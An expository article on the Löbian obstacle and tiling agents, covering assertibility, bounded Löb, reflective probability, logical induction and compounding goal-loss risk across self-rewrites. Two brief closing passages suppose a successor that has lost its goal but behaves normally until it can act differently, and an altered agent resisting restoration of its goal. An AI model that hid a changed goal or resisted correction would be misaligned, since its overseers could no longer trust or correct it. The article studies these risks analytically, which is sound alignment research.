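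Every theorem of K is true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the extra axioms are vacuously true. If the axioms are true when κ is 6, then so are the theorems, which makes the axioms true when κ is 7. The same argument works for every other number. Since the agents' proofs hold for a horizon of any length, the tank never overflows. K can't carry out this argument, because it would then prove its own consistency.

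According to a discussion on the forum page *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, the agents can always approve another agent like themselves because they never discover anything about κ. Even an agent far down the line therefore won't find that κ is too small for it to build another successor.

Parametric polymorphism prevents procrastination but leaves the agent no flexibility. Suppose its rule is to act only if K proves that someone presses the button between step t and step t + κ. This must hold even when κ is 0, so the agent has to press the button immediately, at step t, even if it would do better to wait a minute.

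*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a forum post written after a MIRI workshop, calls the existing solutions "by no means satisfactory". They do solve both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, which the post argues makes their flaws harder to see.

### Assertible but not necessarily true

Weaver begins with the easier case of a machine acting on someone else's proof. A partial fix is to let the machine act on "A is provable" whenever it may act on A. This handles the assistant and the proof of 10^100 symbols, but Weaver gives two examples where it isn't enough.

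In one example, the machine may act if every number n has some property. It has proved that for each n, its theory can prove that n has the property, but it can't prove that all numbers have it. Suppose the property is "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in this theory". If n doesn't encode such a proof, a finite check proves this. If n does, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including that n has the property. So the theory proves that each case is provable, but if it could conclude that all the cases are true, it would prove its own consistency.

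In the other example, the machine has proved "A is true or A is provable". Either should be enough for it to act, but it has proved neither.

Weaver therefore adds a notion of assertibility to the theory. A sentence A is assertible, written Assert(A), if there is a perfect rational justification for it, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. The capture axiom is A → Assert(A), for every sentence A. Weaver does not add the converse, Assert(A) → A, as an axiom because it would guarantee in advance that every justification is correct, including any that relied on that axiom.

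The missing axiom is also what keeps the theory from contradicting itself. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then by capture L is assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false. If Assert(L) → L were an axiom, it would follow that L isn't assertible, which is just what L says, and L would be both true and false. Without that axiom, the argument stops at "L is false". (Weaver also has to do without the rule that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.)

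Weaver proves two theorems about these systems. First, the extended theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Second, if the original theory is true, the extended one never proves Assert(A), Assert(Assert(A)), or any further repetition for a false sentence A of arithmetic. He then lets the machine act on Assert(A) whenever it may act on A. This solves all four problems. For example, if A is either true or provable, then A is assertible either way.

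The original theory must be true, not just consistent. Weaver's example is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. The extension of this theory proves Assert(0 = 1). Since 0 = 1 implies every sentence, the extension also proves Assert(A) for every sentence A, so Weaver's rule would allow a machine to take any action.

A successor that acts by itself is harder to approve, because the builder has to trust every judgement it might make. Weaver proposes letting the successor prove theorems but not act. In a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean protecting the code that takes actions from changes. The machine can then find proofs faster, but it can't improve the way it acts.

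His other proposal allows successors to act, but weakens what they have to prove. Write Assert^m(G) for Assert applied m times to the goal. The builder may act on a proof that its action leads to Assert^κ₁(G), its successor needs Assert^κ₂(G), and so on, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and the same continues forever. The builder can now approve the successor:

1. If the builder builds the successor, the successor takes some action c, after finding a proof that c leads to Assert^κ₂(G).
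2. Whatever the theory proves is assertible, so "if the successor takes c, then Assert^κ₂(G)" is assertible.
3. The successor takes c, so by capture "the successor takes c" is assertible.
4. Assert^κ₂(G) is therefore assertible. This adds one more Assert, which gives Assert^κ₁(G).

κ₁ can't be an ordinary whole number, because the sequence would then reach zero. The equations are still consistent, since any proof uses only finitely many of them and a large enough number satisfies those. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number. He admits that this is nonstandard, but says the two constructions in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft also have "a nonstandard flavor". He doubts that the problem has a standard solution as currently posed.

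It is also unclear how much the builder has gained. In the original problem, it wanted to know that the tank wouldn't overflow. Here it has proved only that the goal is assertible κ₁ times over, and the theory has no axiom for deriving the goal itself from that.

In 2013, Weaver considered adding a truth predicate to the machine's theory, but an ordinary truth predicate that applies to sentences that contain it leads to a contradiction. *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) adds such a predicate, along with one for whether a sentence is meaningful, and proves that the resulting system is consistent. This doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, because Löb's theorem applies to any consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic, with or without a truth predicate.

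### Do Gödel machines meet the obstacle?

Fallenstein and Soares examined self-improving machines in a 2014 paper, *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. In their model, simple designs either can't justify even obviously safe rewrites or trust their successors so much that they can put off an important task forever.

A Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite raises its expected utility, not that the rewrite is certain to achieve a particular goal. Whether the machine faces the obstacle depends on the rewrite.

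Suppose the machine earns 1 unit of reward per step, has 1,000 steps left, and considers making its proof searcher twice as fast. The new searcher may later approve further rewrites. The machine can prove that each rewrite will come with a proof of its usefulness, but it can't conclude from this that the rewrite will be useful. It therefore can't rule out that a later rewrite will reduce its reward to zero. The old searcher might also approve such a rewrite, but this doesn't prove that the new one is better.

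A rewrite that deletes the searcher can be easier to justify. Suppose the rewritten program would earn 1.1 per step, and the axioms include the fact that no program can earn more than this. Deleting the searcher at once earns 1,100 over 1,000 steps. If the machine keeps its old software for one more step, it earns 1 in that step and at most 1.1 in each of the other 999, for a total of at most 1,099.9. The machine can therefore prove, without trusting any future proof, that deleting the searcher at once is better.

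The obstacle therefore seems to apply to Gödel machines whenever the value of a rewrite depends on what the new searcher will approve later. This doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which covers only the rewrites that the machine proves useful. The obstacle will make the machine reject many useful rewrites, including faster proof searchers, but it won't make the machine accept a harmful one if the machine's axioms are true.

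### Will real systems reason by proof?

A common objection is that the obstacle may never arise, because no real system will act only on formal proofs. According to MIRI's summary, Fallenstein and Soares also think real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but they consider proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning currently available.

Several versions of the objection appear in the Open Philanthropy reviews of *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, a paper that implements a limited form of self-trust in HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. One internal reviewer expected agents to be heuristic reasoners that use logic when it is useful, and doubted that the problem would matter for them. Another thought it was probably not an issue for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. An external reviewer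 noted that the paper used self-updating programs to motivate its method but included no test on one.

Soares agreed with much of this. He wrote that practical advanced AI systems will almost certainly not be logic-based, and that MIRI was not trying to build them out of theorem provers. MIRI used logic for its toy models because logic is the main mathematical tool for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7". He also accepted that principled probabilistic reasoning probably wouldn't have the same problems, since people more or less trust themselves most of the time.

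He argued that heuristics don't make the question irrelevant, because a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work very well either. He added that diagonalisation, the kind of argument behind these results, isn't specific to logic. A program that takes a prediction of its own output as input and then outputs the opposite will defeat a heuristic predictor as well as a theorem prover.

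This shows that heuristic reasoners have limits, but not that they face the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle is severe for formal theories because a theory that proves its own soundness proves every sentence. A heuristic reasoner doesn't have to draw every conclusion that follows from its beliefs, so one mistake need not make its other judgments unreliable. For example, a chess program that evaluates one position wrongly can still play well in others.

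According to Soares, most of the remaining disagreement was about other matters, such as how hard it would be to make smarter-than-human systems serve human interests without a principled understanding of how they reason. Compared with the reviewers, he also thought it was easier for basic research to influence what kind of advanced AI comes first.

The argument for proof is stronger when an agent rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of changing the goal, the chance that the goal survives a million rewrites is only about 37%. Testing can't easily establish that a rewrite is even this safe, because 95% confidence that a fault occurs in fewer than one trial in a million requires about three million trials without a failure. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its agents on at most a few hundred tasks. A proof could cover every case, but only for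 faults that the axioms describe.

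## Trust with bounded proofs and with probabilities

The agents that ran into the Löbian obstacle accepted proofs of any length and acted only when they were certain. Real machines can only handle proofs up to some length, and most act on estimates. Either difference might seem to remove the obstacle.

### Capping the length of proofs

□ₙP means "P has a proof of at most n symbols". A computer can settle any claim of this form by checking every string up to that length, but it can't settle every claim of the form □P. Löb's theorem is about □P, so it doesn't directly apply to an agent that relies only on proofs up to a fixed length.

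Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version that does. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that sets the limit on proof length. Suppose one proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) establishes, for every k at once,

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

Then there is a number k̂ such that PA proves p(k) for all k above k̂.

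The limit f has to grow fast enough for this to hold. The condition is

f(k) ≻ E(O(lg k)).

Here lg k is roughly the number of binary digits in k, and a proof of p(k) needs at least that many symbols because it has to include k. E(m) is a bound on how many symbols PA needs to prove that a given m-symbol proof exists. ≻ means f(k) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of the right-hand side. Critch expects E(m) to be roughly proportional to m for practical theorem provers, so a limit of (lg k)² would be enough. For k = 10^100, that is about 110,000 symbols.

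The proof follows the one for Löb's theorem but keeps count of symbols. Let g be a function that grows faster than lg k, but slowly enough that f(k) outgrows E(g(k)). Let ψ(k) be the sentence "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
2. PA can prove that this proof exists, using at most E(g(k)) symbols.
3. Together, the two proofs yield a proof of p(k), and for large k it has fewer than f(k) symbols.
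4. By assumption, p(k) is true if it has a proof that short.
5. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k). This is ψ(k) itself, and a single proof has now established it for all large k.
6. Filling in a particular value of k adds only about lg k symbols, so ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
7. By step 5, p(k) is true.

Capping the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle. Suppose a builder wants to rely on a successor's proofs of p(k), none of which is longer than f(k). If the builder can prove in general that such proofs are reliable, it can also prove p(k) for every large k without the successor.

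The theorem also implies that two FairBots that search only proofs of up to k symbols cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma once k is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All of them either expected both searches to find no proof and both programs to defect, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

Nobody has worked out how large k must be. A journal version of the paper appeared in 2019, but Levine listed the question as open in September 2026, along with the more general question of how much longer the proof of P can be than the proof of □P → P. Getting an explicit threshold would require first showing that the theory itself proves that f grows fast enough, and then using what Levine calls the "repaired" cooperation argument. Duclaux and colleagues have checked proof-based cooperation in Lean 4, a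 program that verifies proofs.

### What it costs to trust short proofs

Critch's theorem concerns a single proof that covers every k, so it does not rule out a separate proof for each length. Let Con(n) be the sentence "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most n symbols". If PA is consistent, it proves Con(n) for each n, because the proof can check every string of at most n symbols. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and n = 1,000, there are about 10^1699 such strings.

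Much shorter proofs exist. Harvey Friedman in 1979 and Pavel Pudlák in 1986 showed that PA can prove Con(n) using a number of symbols polynomial in n, and that no proof is shorter than some fixed power of n. If the polynomial were n², the proof of Con(1,000) would have a million symbols.

The short proofs use a definition of truth. PA can't define truth for all its own sentences, but for each n it can define truth for sentences of at most n symbols, which include every sentence in a proof of at most n symbols. PA can show that its axioms within this length are true and that its rules of inference preserve truth, so every line of such a proof is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, no such proof can contain it.

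The same argument shows that any sentence P with a proof of at most n symbols is true, so PA also has a fairly short proof of □ₙP → P. The builder of the water-tank controller couldn't complete this step. A builder can therefore approve a successor that uses the builder's own theory, as long as the successor ignores proofs above a certain length.

However, the limit on proof length shrinks with every rewrite. Suppose it takes n² symbols to justify trust in n-symbol proofs, and the first agent can handle proofs of 10^12 symbols. Its successor can then use proofs of up to a million symbols, the next agent up to 1,000, and the one after that up to 31. This is like the chain of ever weaker theories, except that every agent keeps the same axioms and only the maximum proof length shrinks.

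Pudlák later showed that for suitable theories the required proof's length is at most proportional to n, so the limit might instead fall by a constant factor with each rewrite. He also showed that this length is at least about n/(log n)². A builder therefore can't use this method to approve a successor that relies on much longer proofs than the builder can handle. It could still approve one that finds proofs of the permitted length a thousand times faster, but the method would work for only a limited number of rewrites.

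### Probabilities that describe themselves

Tarski's theorem, published in the 1930s, shows that an expressive language can't contain a predicate that picks out exactly its own true sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced what it called a "loophole" in this theorem, found by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. A language can contain a symbol for the probabilities assigned to its own sentences, and these probabilities can be almost exactly right about themselves.

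*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains the construction. Let P(φ) be the probability of φ, and let P('φ') be the term for that probability inside the language. Ideally, for all fractions a and b, we would have

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

No P can satisfy this principle. Let G be the sentence "P('G') is less than 1". If P(G) is below 1, the principle implies that P(G) = 1. If P(G) = 1, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('G') is less than 1, and the principle implies that P(G) is below 1. Both cases are contradictory.

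Christiano and his co-authors therefore kept only one direction:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Under the weaker principle, the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 30%" must have a probability of exactly 30%. If its probability were 20%, P would assign probability 1 to that probability being below 30%, and therefore to the sentence itself. If it were 40%, P would assign the sentence probability 0. At exactly 30%, P assigns probability 1 to the sentence's probability being between 29.99% and 30.01%, but only 30% to its being below 30%.

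The proof that such a P exists uses the set of all coherent probability distributions over the extended language. It maps each distribution Q to the nonempty set of distributions that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "Q('φ') lies between a and b". Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one distribution belongs to the set it is mapped to, so it gives probability 1 to every true statement of this form about itself. The argument doesn't provide a way to compute that distribution.

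Even this distribution can't be certain that the weaker principle holds for all sentences, because that would lead to a contradiction. This matters for a builder, which needs to approve a successor's reasoning in general and not one sentence at a time. (A similar principle for expected values does better, since some systems of expectations satisfy it and are certain that they do.)

*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* describes another defect, found by Benya Fallenstein. Under the weaker principle, P(G) must be 1, so P assigns probability 1 to P('G') being above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. But P also assigns probability 1 to P('G') being below 1, because that is what G states. No ordinary number is below 1 and above all the numbers 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, so P gives probability zero to every theory in which numbers and probabilities are the ordinary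 ones. Weakening the rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities can avoid this.

Christiano also asked whether a formula could define a distribution that is right about the formula's own values. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* also uses Kakutani's theorem to address this question. "Limit-computable" means that a program can compute estimates that converge to each probability. This has the same drawback as coherence in the limit.

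### The self-trust theorem

Logical inductors, the reasoners that meet the criterion in *Logical Induction*, are computable, and they also come to trust their own later beliefs. Their probabilities are prices that no efficient trader can exploit without limit, and P_n(φ) is the price on day n of a share that pays 1 if φ is true. A trader is a fast program that buys and sells these shares, and it exploits the prices if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains keep growing. Garrabrant and colleagues proved the following for any list of sentences φ_n and thresholds p_n that a fast program can produce:

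E_n[1(φ_n) · Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)] ≳ p_n · E_n[Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)].

In this formula, E_n is the inductor's expectation on day n, and f(n) is a later day. The indicator 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if false. Ind is 0 if the later probability is at or below p_n, and rises to 1 as that probability passes slightly above p_n. The sign ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right side by an amount that approaches zero as n grows.

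This roughly means "if I will later think that φ is more than 95% likely, then φ is at least 95% likely". For example, suppose an inductor gives a 40% chance that its later probability for "the digit is 3" will be above 95%. Once it has learned to trust itself, it must give at least a 0.4 × 0.95 = 38% chance that this happens and the digit is 3.

Ind rises gradually because of sentences such as "on day f(n), this sentence will have a probability below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so trusting that probability would be a mistake. The later probability will be so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. With a gradual cut-off, a probability barely above 0.5 gets very little weight.

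If PA is consistent, a logical inductor over PA also comes to trust that PA has no short proof of a contradiction, where "short" can mean any computable bound. For every computable function h, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most h(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. A proof of the same claim would need at least some power of h(n) symbols. But the inductor's probability that PA has no proof of a contradiction of any length stays below 1 even in the limit, because PA can't prove this.

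A logical inductor does more than trust every theory until a contradiction turns up, which would be enough to satisfy this guarantee. If a fast program lists inconsistent theories, the inductor learns to assign, by day n, a high probability that the nth one is inconsistent, even when the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by then.

These guarantees hold only in the limit. If someone set every price to zero on day 23, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, so the self-trust theorem would not help an agent that had to approve a rewrite that day.

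### From trusting beliefs to approving actions

An agent that trusts its later beliefs may be justified in leaving a decision to its later self. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure payment of 0.5 and a bet that pays 1 if φ is true. Today it gives φ a probability of 0.4, so it would take the payment. It expects that by tomorrow its probability for φ will be either 0.8 or 0, with equal chances.

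If the agent trusts those later probabilities, waiting is better. Tomorrow's version will take the bet if its probability is 0.8 and the payment if it is 0, for an average of

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

The agent can rely on tomorrow's better-informed version of itself without having to predict which option that version will choose, which is what the builder of the tank controller wanted.

But the example assumes that tomorrow's version has the same goal. Suppose it has the same accurate beliefs but tries to make the payoff as low as possible. It takes the sure payment when φ has a probability of 0.8 and the bet when φ is certainly false, which yields 0.25 on average. Its accurate beliefs lower the payoff, since a successor that always took the bet would average 0.4. The self-trust theorem does not guarantee that a successor has the same goal.

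The theorem also compares the present and future prices of one inductor. If a rewrite replaces the reasoning program with a different one, the new program's beliefs aren't the old program's future beliefs, so the theorem doesn't imply that the old program trusts them. Even if both programs are logical inductors, they can disagree about independent sentences in the limit.

An agent's choice can also affect the facts its beliefs are about. Let G be the sentence "P('G') is below 0.1", and suppose that action A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if it is true, while action B always pays 5. A distribution with the weaker reflection property gives G a probability of 0.1, so A's expected payoff is 9. But suppose the distribution also assigns probability 1 to the agent choosing B. The reflection principle then doesn't restrict the probability of G given that the agent chooses A. That conditional probability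 could be close to 1, in which case the agent chooses B and gets only 5. This is the five-and-ten problem again, which accurate beliefs about one's own probabilities don't solve.

Abram Demski, who described the original five-and-ten problem with Garrabrant, has returned to tiling agents with several colleagues since 2024. They look for conditions under which an agent that uses updateless decision theory would approve a copy of itself. The question becomes whether a successor's way of choosing is best by the present agent's standards, rather than whether its proofs are sound. Even a complete answer would depend on the agent having sensible estimates for actions it doesn't take.

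### Giving up knowledge of one's own knowledge

Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) looks for the obstacle in the logics that philosophers and game theorists use to model knowledge and belief. In these logics, Kφ means "the agent knows φ". The most common logic of knowledge, S5, includes the axiom Kφ → φ, since nobody can know something false, and the agent knows this axiom too. S5 also implies Kφ → KKφ, so an agent that knows something knows that it knows it. If the agent can form sentences about its own knowledge, Löb's theorem applies to K, so the agent knows every sentence, true or false.

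The standard logic of belief, KD45, has a similar problem. It requires beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily true. By Löb's theorem, an agent that believes its own beliefs are consistent must also believe a contradiction.

Ahrenbach proposes two logics without the rules that an agent that knows something knows that it knows it, and that an agent that believes something believes that it believes it. The stronger logic adds an axiom called Reasonable Belief, which says that if an agent believes φ, it doesn't believe that it fails to know φ. The weaker one requires only that an agent that believes φ doesn't know that it fails to know φ. Löb's theorem no longer follows for either knowledge or belief.

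This isn't enough to avoid paradox, because both logics still contain Kφ → φ and a rule that the agent knows every theorem. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, then D would be true, and the agent wouldn't know it. So the agent doesn't know D. But that is D itself, so D is a theorem, and by the rule the agent knows it. This contradiction is a form of the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague described in 1960. Its derivation doesn't use the assumption that Ahrenbach drops.

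The argument doesn't apply to belief as these logics define it, because a belief can be false. Nor does it apply to Weaver's notion of assertibility, because his theory has no axiom that whatever is assertible is true. But an agent that can't conclude "φ" from "my successor believes φ" needs another reason to let the successor act, such as an estimate of how often the successor's beliefs are right.

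### A thousand rewrites

An agent that accepts a small risk at each rewrite also has to consider how the risks add up. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of losing the goal, the goal has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of surviving 1,000 rewrites and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. With a one-in-a-million risk at each rewrite, the chance of surviving a million rewrites is also about 37%.

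More generally, let r_i be the chance that the ith rewrite loses the goal if all the earlier ones have kept it. The chance of surviving n rewrites is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r_n).

If every r_i is below 1, the chance of surviving infinitely many rewrites is above zero exactly when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite. That chance is the product of the factors 1 − r_i. Each factor is at most e^(−r_i), so the product is at most e^(−(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)), and if the sum grows without limit, the product goes to zero. If the sum is finite, then from some rewrite onwards the remaining risks add up to less than 1. The chance of surviving all of those rewrites is at least 1 minus the sum of their risks, and multiplying by the finitely many earlier factors, which are all positive, leaves it above zero.

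The following table starts with a risk of 0.1% in each case.

| Risk at the ith rewrite | Survival after 1,000 | Survival after 1,000,000 | Survival forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 36.8% | less than 10^−400 | 0 |
| 0.001/i | 99.3% | 98.6% | 0 |
| 0.001/i² | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

In the middle row, the risk shrinks towards zero, but the goal is still certain to be lost eventually. This hardly matters in practice, because the goal's chance of surviving would fall to one-half only after about 6 × 10^300 rewrites. For any number of rewrites a real machine could carry out, the total risk matters more than whether an infinite sum converges.

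Evidence that the risks shrink is hard to find. Testing each rewrite separately soon becomes impractical. In the last row, the thousandth rewrite is allowed a risk of only one in a billion, and confirming that would take about three billion trials without a failure.

A record of successful rewrites is easier to obtain than a proof, but the conclusions it supports depend on one's initial assumptions. Suppose every rewrite has the same unknown risk of failure, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. After n successes, Laplace's rule of succession puts the risk of the next rewrite at 1/(n + 2). These estimates shrink, but their sum is infinite, and the initial probability of surviving n rewrites is only 1/(n + 1).

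The result is very different if there is a real chance that the method of rewriting never fails. Suppose this chance is 90%, and that otherwise each rewrite has a 1% risk. The first rewrite then has an overall risk of 0.1%, as in the table, but the goal has a 90% chance of surviving forever. After 500 successes, the estimated risk of the next rewrite is about 7 in a million, and it keeps falling fast enough that the sum of the risks over all rewrites is finite.

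A proof that covers all future rewrites could justify assigning such a high probability to the claim that the method never fails. The remaining risk would lie mainly in assumptions that all the rewrites share, such as the assumption that the axioms describe the hardware correctly. If those assumptions hold, they don't add a new risk with every rewrite. This is a good reason to want a theorem about agents that approve copies of themselves, even if the agents otherwise reason with probabilities.

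The self-trust theorem doesn't provide this, because it guarantees that the inductor's shortfall in self-trust approaches zero but doesn't say how quickly. The shortfalls could shrink like 0.001/i and still have an infinite sum. The shortfalls also concern beliefs, and would be only one part of the risk to a goal.

Extra checks could reduce the risk of each rewrite. If each check independently catches nine out of ten faults that the others miss, six additional checks reduce a risk of 0.1% to one in a billion, the level required in the last row for the thousandth rewrite. The millionth rewrite would need twelve. But if all the checkers miss the same kind of fault, adding more checkers like them doesn't reduce the risk from that kind of fault.

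A long record is also good evidence only if someone would have noticed a failure. A successor that had lost the goal of keeping the tank from overflowing might operate the valves as usual for years, until it reached a situation where its new goal required different actions.

The calculation assumes that a lost goal never comes back. Suppose instead that each rewrite still has a 0.1% risk of losing the goal, but a lost goal has a 10% chance of being restored before the next rewrite. In the long run, the agent would have the right goal about 99% of the time. Something would have to keep a correct copy of the goal and have the power to restore it, and the altered agent might have reason to resist.
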